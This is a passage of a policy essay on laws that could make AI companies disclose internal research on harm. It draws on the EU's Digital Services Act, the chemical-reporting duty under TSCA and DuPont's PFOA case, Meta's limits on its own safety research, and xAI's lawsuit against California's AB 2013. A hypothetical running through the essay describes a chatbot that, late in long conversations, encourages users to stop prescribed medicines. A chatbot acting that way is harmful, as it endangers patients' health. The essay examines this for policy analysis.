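Meta and TikTok face similar allegations. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable results. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides. When the Commission described its enforcement over researcher access in May 2026, it mentioned only one fine, against X. It had also accepted commitments from AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site.

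The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or instead accept binding promises to change its practices (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These promises are much stronger than voluntary pledges because the Commission can punish a breach. But researchers depend on the Commission to act, since the EU's courts have not settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA.

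The Commission is also under political pressure. In January 2026 the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published the X decision and presented it as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling reject that description, at least for the part of the decision about researchers, which concerned access to posts that were already public. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* announces a call for evidence for an evaluation of the law. EU legislators could use the results to weaken Article 40, or the Commission could bring fewer cases.

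### ChatGPT and AI search

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large. It does not cover AI systems as such, but on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

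The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but its effect on ordinary chat is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging, which suggests that ordinary chat could fall outside the designation.

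The answer matters a lot for research like Mara's. Suppose her chatbot were ChatGPT, and an outside psychologist wanted to study whether it encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicines. The DSA's systemic risks include harm to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being, so the subject should qualify. But if the chatbot searched the web early in a conversation and answered without searching after a hundred messages, OpenAI might argue that only the early part belonged to the search engine, and not the later part, where Mara found the worst advice.

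The psychologist could not avoid this problem by asking for public data, because people's conversations with a chatbot are mostly private. Asking for public data is more useful on X, where anyone can read most of the material.

AI features inside an existing search engine are easier to reach. In the first week of the new rules, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch applied for data on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this. However, AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request, and Weller said later in September that nobody had approval. Italy's coordinator has separately asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode over possible harm to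 news publishers, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

### Research that Article 40 does not reach

Most AI research falls outside Article 40. A chatbot with 20 million EU users would be too small, and so would the homework tutor that Mara's company sells to schools. A model that a company uses only internally is not covered, however dangerous, because it is neither a platform nor a search engine. The DSA's list of risks does not include job losses from AI, which OpenAI's economists study, so a researcher would have to connect them to a listed risk, such as an effect on fundamental rights.

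Article 40 also gives Mara no right of access as an employee. She doesn't belong to a qualifying research organisation, and she could hardly declare herself independent of the company that pays her. She also couldn't safely tell an outside psychologist which logs to request, because her confidentiality agreement probably bars her from revealing that they exist.

A researcher who left the company for a university could apply for data like any other academic, and would know far better than most what to ask for. Her former employer might then accuse her of using confidential knowledge to write the application. The delegated act does not specify whether she may use that knowledge.

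## A US law that makes companies report their own findings

Article 40 requires a company to hand over data only after an outsider asks for it. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law from 1976, requires chemical companies to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about certain dangers without being asked. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress wanted this duty because of vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing ingredient of plastics. Since 1977 the EPA has received more than 20,000 reports of substantial risk.

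### What section 8(e) requires

The duty applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical commercially. Under the U.S. Code, a company must "immediately inform" the head of EPA when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company must report even if it hasn't proved the harm or broken any law. It is exempt only if it knows the agency already has the information. EPA's guidance gives companies 30 calendar days to report, according to J. J. Keller's *Substantial risk notice*.

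A company may take over its employees' responsibility for reporting what they find. In return, it must tell an employee whether it sent her finding to the EPA and, if not, that she has the right to send it herself. Mara has no such protection at her AI company, where a manager can set her paper aside without telling her.

Each day of delay is a separate violation, and in 2004 the maximum penalty was $32,500 a day. EPA charges the full amount for every day only when the missing report directly disrupted its response to a serious danger, and otherwise it generally charges much less. For one ten-day delay, it calculated $32,500 for the first day and a thirtieth of that for each of the other nine, for a total of $42,250. Anyone who breaks the law knowingly and wilfully can also go to prison.

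### What a company may keep secret

When an employee reports a danger to California's attorney general under SB 53, the report stays largely out of public view. By contrast, Section 14 of U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) generally protects trade secrets but does not let a company use them to keep a chemical's health and safety studies secret once the chemical is on the market. The EPA must still withhold details that would reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. Companies usually have to justify a secrecy claim when they make it, and most claims expire after ten years unless renewed.

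Under a similar rule for AI, a government agency would decide which parts of Mara's paper on prescribed medicines could stay secret.

A published study can still be much less useful if the company keeps the chemical's name secret. When DuPont gave EPA three studies of rats that had inhaled chemicals, it claimed the chemicals' identities as confidential business information. A worker who reads that an unnamed spray is toxic to rats cannot tell whether it is the one he uses. Similarly, if a report described a serious fault in an unnamed chatbot, its users could not tell that the fault was in the one they use.

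### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that stays in the human body for years, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. It should have told EPA within weeks, but the agency did not learn of the data for almost 20 years.

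The data came out through a lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for people who said that DuPont had contaminated their drinking water, obtained company documents during the case and sent copies to EPA in March 2001. They also revealed that DuPont had found PFOA in local tap water at levels above its own safety guideline. A settlement memo posted by EPA (2013) gives the dates:

| Finding | When DuPont had it | When EPA received it |
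|---|---|---|
| PFOA passes from pregnant women to their babies | June 1981 | March 2001, from Bilott |
| Tap water near the plant exceeded DuPont's guideline | 1987, confirmed in 1988 and 1991 | March 2001, from Bilott |
| Three inhalation studies on rats | July and August 1997 | December 2004, from DuPont |
| High levels of PFOA in the blood of 12 local people | By 5 August 2004 | 15 September 2004, from Bilott |

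In 1997 EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's waste permit, for all "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont sent some information but left out the 1981 data on mothers and babies. It sent the rat studies only after EPA had filed its first complaint, and they came in 41 boxes of mostly material the agency already had.

EPA calculated that the maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million. In December 2005 it settled all eight of its allegations against DuPont for a $10.25 million penalty, plus $6.25 million that the company would spend on research and school science projects. The penalty comes to about $1,400 for each day that DuPont withheld the 1981 data.

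EPA had reasons to accept so little. No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under section 8(e), and DuPont planned to argue that the human data only confirmed animal studies it had already submitted. If a judge had agreed that DuPont's failure to report had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the maximum penalty for the 1981 data would have fallen to $6.1 million. A five-year time limit might have reduced or eliminated the penalty. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reported that DuPont settled "without any admission of liability" and that a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently.

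The settlement was still the largest administrative penalty EPA had obtained under any law. After the agency filed its first complaint in July 2004, other companies sent in significantly more information about risks, which suggests that some had withheld information until they saw EPA enforce the law.

The missing information also affected people's drinking water. In 2002 DuPont agreed to supply other water where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion. By 2006 the threshold was 0.5 parts per billion, 300 times lower. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the agency's drinking water orders drew partly on information gathered through the settlement, though the science had also advanced.

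### The amnesty of the 1990s

Many other companies besides DuPont had unreported studies. In February 1991 EPA offered a partial amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program, to companies that searched their old files and handed in what they should already have reported. EPA (1991) acknowledged complaints from some companies that very high penalties discouraged them from looking. Participating companies paid a set amount for each study and did not have to admit a violation.

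Several companies paid $1 million, which remained the highest payment under section 8(e) until the DuPont settlement. Those companies had probably broken the law many times, since the programme charged them per study. By 1991 the reporting duty had been in force for about 14 years, and EPA evidently had no reliable way to find out what companies were leaving out.

DuPont took part and signed a settlement with EPA in 1996, but the agency still did not receive the data on mothers and babies. The amnesty also made it harder for EPA to punish the company later. DuPont argued that the agency had waived penalties over the contaminated tap water, and the judge said she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the agreements. EPA agreed to count penalties for the water data only up to 1996.

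An amnesty can get companies to report old studies that their lawyers would otherwise prefer to withhold. But if companies come to expect an amnesty every decade or so, they have less reason to report on time.

### Does forced disclosure discourage research?

Opponents of disclosure laws fear that companies will respond by doing less research on harm, since a company cannot report a finding it never made. If DuPont had expected to send EPA the results of its 1981 study, it might not have tested its pregnant workers at all.

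Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built an economic model of this worry in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In the model, a company does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, it announces only good results. When it says nothing, buyers become somewhat suspicious, but they cannot tell whether it hid a bad result or never ran a test.

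Suppose a test costs 10 and is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. The company gains 24 from publishing a good result and loses 24 from publishing a bad one. If it is allowed to hide a bad result, it expects to gain 2 (half of 24, minus 10 for the test), so it runs the test. If it must publish whatever it finds, the possible gain and loss cancel out and it expects to lose 10, so it doesn't run the test. The public then misses a 50% chance of hearing good news.

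This example assumes that outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested. If they could, they would take silence after a test to mean a bad result, so a company with a bad result would lose 24 whether it published or not. Requiring companies to announce each study in advance would therefore remove the benefit of hiding results. But in this example the company would still expect to lose 10 by testing, so it would not run the study.

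The effect is less harsh in Polinsky and Shavell's model than in the example, because testing keeps some value under mandatory disclosure. A company that knows the true risk can set a better price, so some companies would still test, but fewer than if they could hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell when each is better. Their model also leaves out one benefit of private research, that a company might fix a fault it has found without telling anyone.

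A duty to test changes the outcome:

| Rule | Does the company test? | Company's expected result | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may hide bad results | Yes | A gain of 2 | Good results only |
| It must publish any results | No | 0, because it avoids the test | Nothing |
| It must test and publish | Yes | A loss of 10 | Every result |

Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly regulate testing. But regulators know less than companies about what to test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA require tests of chemicals, but more than 60,000 chemicals were already on the US market in the late 1970s, too many for the agency to write a test for each.

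A duty to test also needs strong enforcement. Once the company in the example has paid for the test and received a bad result, publishing it would cost another 24, so the company will hide the result unless it expects a larger penalty. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to be more than 240. DuPont's chance of being caught depended on a lawyer who was suing it for other reasons, and EPA then settled for a small fraction of the maximum penalty.

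Liability could achieve some of what a reporting law would. If a company had to compensate everyone its product injured, even when it had taken proper care, buyers in the model would not need to know the risk. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure would then have the same effect, and the company would still want to know the risk to set its price. But a patient who dies after stopping his medicine on a chatbot's advice cannot be compensated, and his family may never read the conversation. Real lawsuits also often depend on what a company knew, which gives it a reason to avoid learning about the risks.

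### What Meta did after the 2021 leak

Meta's conduct since 2021 is a partial test of the objection. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, exposed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. No law required Meta to publish such research, but it could no longer count on keeping it private. That September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported some of the findings, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to senior colleagues that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* describes the email as a proposal to do less of this research, though Zuckerberg wrote only of considering a change of approach.

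Two former Meta researchers later told the US Senate that the company did change its approach. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) says that lawyers began to review research plans, data and reports on sensitive subjects, and that Meta controlled which questions researchers could ask. Sattizahn's first studies of virtual reality found that 44% of users reported some harm, from rudeness to sexual advances, in the previous three weeks. He says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says the company told him to erase evidence from Germany that adults or other users had asked children for nude photos and sex acts.

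*Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) describes similar limits on research into children's safety in virtual reality. Savage says Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced, and turned down research that would have addressed its lack of records on underage users. She could not tell senators what percentage of children had suffered harm because Meta had not let her study this.

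A Meta spokesperson replied that the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that since early 2022 Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. Meta said this work had led to new parental supervision tools. The number of studies is good evidence that Meta kept doing safety research, but it is not evidence against the claim that lawyers removed the most damaging questions.

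Court documents support part of the former researchers' account. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read four documents containing messages that Meta researchers exchanged in 2022 and 2023. According to the court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, researchers reported that lawyers had advised them to remove passages about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Other messages were about efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

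Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found probable cause to believe that the company had used legal advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had committed misconduct. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

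In January 2026 two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which backs Meta, reports one court's finding that the research still existed in versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. That finding supports Meta's denial for those four documents, but does not settle what happened to Sattizahn's evidence in Germany. The other court held that legal advice on the direction of future research stays confidential unless the company destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. A company could therefore take confidential advice on which harms not to study. In July the District of Columbia's appeals court let Williams's order stand because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

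This evidence suggests that the objection is sound, because a company that expects its findings to come out may study harm less openly. But leaks and lawsuits were reportedly enough to make Meta do this, even though it had no duty to publish. AI companies also face leaks and lawsuits, so keeping disclosure voluntary would not guarantee that they continue to look for harm.

The two causes are hard to separate. Meta was already facing a large group of lawsuits when its lawyers gave the advice. Lee (2026) reported that jurors at a New Mexico trial in March 2026 watched recorded testimony by Zuckerberg about what the company's leaders had known from internal research. A company whose own studies are used against it in court has good reason to worry about its next study.

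A law like section 8(e) would not have solved the problem that Savage describes, because it applies only to information a company obtains. Sattizahn also alleges that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. Legislators could treat a contractor's records as the company's own and require companies to measure specific things, such as how many children use a product. Lawyers could then no longer block such a study by calling it risky.

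Requiring the company to report its findings would also take some pressure off its staff, because an employee who prepares a legally required report does not have to accuse her employer of anything. Savage told senators she feared her testimony would put former colleagues at risk, and Grassley (2026) asked Meta about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

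A version of section 8(e) for AI would probably cover Mara's finding about medicines, since bad medical advice is a risk to health. If she gave the company her result five weeks before the new chatbot's launch, the company would have to report it at least five days before the launch. The law would not cover her study of the homework tutor, because lower exam scores are not an injury. It also would not let OpenAI's economists release an estimate of job losses.

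Legislators would have to decide how serious a fault must be before a company has to report it. EPA has received its 20,000 reports over almost half a century, but an AI company that tests its models automatically could find thousands of failures in a week. If it reported all of them, officials might overlook the serious ones. Toxicologists also have established ways to judge whether a dose is dangerous, but there is no agreed standard for how often a chatbot may give bad advice before the risk becomes substantial.

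Findings about chatbots also go out of date faster than findings about chemicals. PFOA was the same substance in 2001 as in 1981, so the old study was still useful when EPA finally received it. A company can change a chatbot overnight, so a report on last month's version may describe a fault that no longer exists or miss a new one. A useful law would therefore require follow-up reports after major updates, which would cost more than a single notice about a chemical.

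Some AI research is more dangerous to publish than research on chemical hazards. A detailed study of how a model's safeguards fail could help an attacker, whereas the finding that PFOA crosses the placenta does not help anyone poison people. Section 14's exception for manufacturing processes would not cover such a study, so an AI law would need a separate exception for methods of attack. The law would also have to address compensation claims over disclosed trade secrets, an issue in xAI's lawsuit against a California disclosure law.

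Evidence about AI is also easier to lose than evidence about PFOA. PFOA takes more than four years to fall by half in human blood, so long after people near the plant had drunk the water, outsiders could still test them. Mara's evidence is in conversation logs that her company controls. If the company deletes them, users may still have a few conversations on their phones, but no outsider could recalculate the 11% figure. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to keep, for 30 years, records of alleged harm to their employees' health. An AI law would need a similar rule for logs, with strict limits on who may read them, because they contain what people told a chatbot about their illnesses.

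## xAI's lawsuit against a California disclosure law

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is suing over AB 2013, a California disclosure law on training data. It argues that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without paying for them and forces the company to speak. AB 2013 does not cover researchers' findings, but these are also the main arguments companies could make against a law that required them to disclose findings of harm.

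### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The requirement applies to both free and paid systems released since January 2022. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national security.

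The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the data or where it came from, how much there is (a range is enough), whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, whether the company bought it, and why the company cleaned or altered it. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that reproduces much of a court order in the case, lists all twelve.

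OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and data from users, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). xAI posted a similarly general summary just before the law took effect.

### What xAI says it would reveal

xAI sued in December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed that January, the company asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continues. It says its trade secrets include the sources of its datasets, their size and its methods of cleaning them. A rival that learned of a useful source could go and get the same data.

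The motion gives legal data as an example. Many developers would collect judgments from the courts' own websites, but one might find better material on a less obvious site, such as Justia, and keep its advantage until the others found out.

In that example, a summary that named Justia would give away the advantage, while one that mentioned "public legal documents" would reveal almost nothing. xAI complains that the law does not make clear which level of detail it requires, and that a high-level summary could mean 100 words or 100 pages. xAI says the summary it has posted reveals no secrets, but fears that California will reject it for lacking detail.

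California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also argues that the summaries help people choose between products. So far the state has the stronger argument, because xAI is objecting mostly to demands that nobody has made. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) called the law modest on its face and noted that the state had not yet enforced it. California could settle much of the dispute by promising to accept summaries as general as OpenAI's, but the public would then learn little from them.

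### Does forced disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on how this applies to trade secrets is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

Monsanto had to register each of its pesticides with the EPA before selling it. Registration required health, safety and environmental data, on which Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to release most of these data to the public and to use them when it assessed competitors' products, and Monsanto sued.

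The justices agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But they held that whether the EPA had taken it depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then told it | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could release safety data | No |
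| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not release data that Monsanto had marked, and the agency accepted, as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could release most health and safety data | No |

In the middle period, Monsanto relied on an explicit promise. After 1978 it knew the terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides. Even where releasing the data might be a taking, the justices would not stop the EPA from doing so, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards.

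The timing of the law supports xAI's case for its older models. xAI says it began work in spring 2023, months before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and expected state and federal law to keep protecting its secrets. It released its first model that November. The argument is much weaker for Grok-4, which came out in July 2025, ten months after Newsom signed the law.

However, California never promised xAI secrecy the way the EPA had promised it to Monsanto. xAI relies on general trade secret law, and the justices rejected a similar argument about Monsanto's earliest data. They held that a general ban on officials leaking secrets did not guarantee confidentiality, partly because the pesticide industry had long been regulated. xAI can reply that AI had no such history of regulation in early 2023.

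It can also point out that Monsanto received a registration in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides and refused to treat permission to sell raisins, an ordinary product, as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. A court would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a dangerous pesticide or an ordinary product, and the answer might depend on how much harm the public already knew about.

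Amy Kapczynski, a law professor, would give legislatures more freedom. She argues that they can make disclosure a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps show what the product is. Her rule would cover secret data about the risks of consumer products, and probably summaries of training data. But xAI cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that would have revealed the ingredients of cigarettes.

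xAI also has a theory that would make its expectations irrelevant. The whole value of a trade secret lies in keeping others out, it argues, so a law that lets everyone in seizes the property outright, whatever the company knew beforehand. If courts accepted this, even a company that collected its data after AB 2013 had passed could demand compensation. But the theory is hard to square with *Monsanto*, where the justices also stressed the right to keep others out and still asked what the company had been told.

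On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in central California, refused to block the law. He found xAI unlikely to win on this claim "based on the Complaint as pled", as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He accepted that datasets matter in AI development but criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI might do better if it showed a judge an actual dataset under seal and explained how a rival would use the knowledge.

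### Does forced disclosure compel speech?

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and this right covers statements of fact. When a law compels speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government must have a compelling reason for the law, and the law must go no further than that reason requires.

Courts review laws on commercial speech more leniently. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

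xAI wants strict scrutiny, and its main support is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. X, the social media company, had challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the state on their moderation of content. The reports had to explain whether and how a platform defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and refused to block the law, according to JURIST's *X loses preliminary injunction request against California content moderation law* (2023).

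In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, reversed that decision. It held that the reports on these categories were probably not commercial speech, because a platform that has to define hate speech is taking a position on a political controversy, and the state had chosen the categories. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. It suggested that the state could have asked whether a platform moderated certain kinds of content without making it define them. The ruling did not affect the duty to post terms of service.

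xAI describes *X Corp.* as a ruling against compelled reports on terms of service and moderation policies, which makes it sound broader than it was. The number of data points in a dataset is not a political opinion. xAI replies that an official analysis of AB 2013 mentioned identifying and reducing bias, and that California is therefore trying to influence what Grok says.

Bernal didn't accept this. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, he found that the law gives customers facts they can use to choose a product, such as whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He thought there was a "distinct possibility" that xAI would still win, because evidence might later show that such general summaries do little for consumers, but xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He also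 rejected xAI's claim that the law was unconstitutionally vague, because the law gives a precise list of topics for the "high-level summary".

### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and companies must still post their summaries.

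The appeal is only about whether to block AB 2013 temporarily, so neither outcome would settle whether the law is constitutional. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that undermines other disclosure laws, even if xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) loses. For instance, the appeals court could leave AB 2013 in force for now but tell Bernal to apply a stricter test, which lawyers would then cite against the next transparency law. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) instead asks the court to adopt a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about products.

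### Four designs for a disclosure law

No court has ruled on a law that makes AI companies disclose their researchers' findings of harm, so the ratings below are inferences from the cases above and a few others.

| Design | Exposure to the property claim | Exposure to the speech claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company must publish full papers | High if they contain methods | High, because papers contain opinions |
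| The company must publish summaries | Fairly low, but higher as the detail increases | Low for measurements, high for contested judgements |
| The company must report to a regulator in confidence | Low, unless the state breaks a promise of secrecy | Low for existing findings, high for new opinions about risk |
| An outside expert, bound to secrecy, reviews the evidence | Low | Low, because the expert does the talking |

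**Full papers.** Suppose a law made Mara's company publish her whole paper on the chatbot and prescribed medicines. Competitors could copy whatever it revealed about training, and they would still know it even if a court later ruled for the company. The paper might also argue that the company should have delayed the launch, and the company would then have to distribute an opinion it rejects. Giving Mara a right to publish the paper herself would avoid most of the speech problem but not the property problem, because competitors could still read the training details.

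**Public summaries.** A summary can leave out the recipe. The speech claim then depends largely on the question the law asks. "In what share of long conversations did the chatbot encourage users to stop a prescribed medicine?" calls for a number, although the company might quarrel with the definition of "encourage". "Is the chatbot manipulative?" calls for a verdict, and a court might well treat it like the questions about hate speech in *X Corp.*

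A November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws fits this distinction. The Ninth Circuit held that the state can make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Mara's 11% figure resembles a report of a company's own emissions, because the company measures its own product. An estimate of what chatbots will do to public health over ten years looks more like a report of climate-related financial risks.

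A confidential report lets the company keep its secret, so the company has little basis for a claim under *Monsanto*. Federal law already gives people immunity for some confidential disclosures of trade secrets to officials. But if a legislature guarantees permanent secrecy and then allows disclosure after a scandal, companies that reported under the old rule will be in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. The legislature could avoid this by stating at the start that the regulator may release findings of harm.

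Keeping disclosures confidential does less to answer the speech claim. A California law on children's use of the internet required companies to assess how their services might harm children and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept them confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit still found that this duty probably violated the First Amendment, because companies had to form and write down opinions about harm. The trial court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, then issued a further injunction in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A law that requires a company to pass on a result it already has, as chemical companies must, is therefore probably safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that requires it to write a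 new assessment of its dangers.

A state could appoint an expert, bound to secrecy, to read Mara's paper and the logs behind it and announce whether the evidence supports her finding. The company would not have to say anything, and its competitors would not see the recipe. The company might still object to letting the expert in. In its motion, xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. But the Court also accepted that health and safety inspections are generally not takings, so a review limited to safety should be easier to defend.

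The expert's review is probably the easiest of the four to defend in court, but it would give other scientists the least information, because they would see only the expert's conclusion. A legislature could combine it with a public summary. The company would publish the rate, and the expert would decide any dispute about whether a further detail is a secret.

### What a rival could use in a finding of harm

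*Monsanto* also gives a legal reason to treat findings of harm differently from training methods. In a footnote, the US Supreme Court explained that disclosure can take a trade secret when it lets competitors improve their own products. If disclosure reveals harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss comes from customers valuing the product less, which the Court said cannot be the taking of a trade secret. So even if an undisclosed fault in a chatbot met the legal definition of a trade secret, a company would struggle to claim compensation for customers who left after hearing about it.

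Most of Mara's paper passes this test easily. Competitors could hurt the company by using the 11% figure in an advertisement, but they could also have found the fault themselves by talking to the chatbot for long enough. Her method of measuring it might help them test their own products, which the public has good reason to want.

The explanation of the cause is more sensitive. Suppose Mara traced the fault to a stage of training that rewarded answers users liked. Many developers know that this can make a model too agreeable, so the company would lose little if she disclosed it. Disclosing the exact mixture of data and rewards could do more harm, because a competitor could copy the parts that worked. She could leave that out and still warn doctors about the fault, but other researchers would then have trouble testing her explanation.

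The method and the finding are easiest to separate when the finding describes how a released product behaves. They are harder to separate in at least three other situations:

- The design is itself the danger, as with the hard-to-monitor models that worried Balesni.
- The model is unreleased. A warning that it can carry out a certain cyberattack also tells competitors what is now possible, and perhaps that the company is ahead of them.
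- The evidence is commercial. If an OpenAI economist's paper on job losses included a table showing which industries use ChatGPT most, the table would help a rival's sales team. The economist could publish the estimate and combine the industries into larger groups.

In these cases a short delay or a confidential report may be reasonable.

xAI draws a similar line in its own motion. It complains that AB 2013 does not require developers to warn the public about dangers, and argues that consumers learn far more from tests of how a model performs than from lists of its training data. It points out that it already publishes some test results, including checks for political bias. Having argued this, xAI would find it awkward to claim that a law requiring the results of safety tests mainly helps its competitors. It could still object that the state has no right to make it speak.
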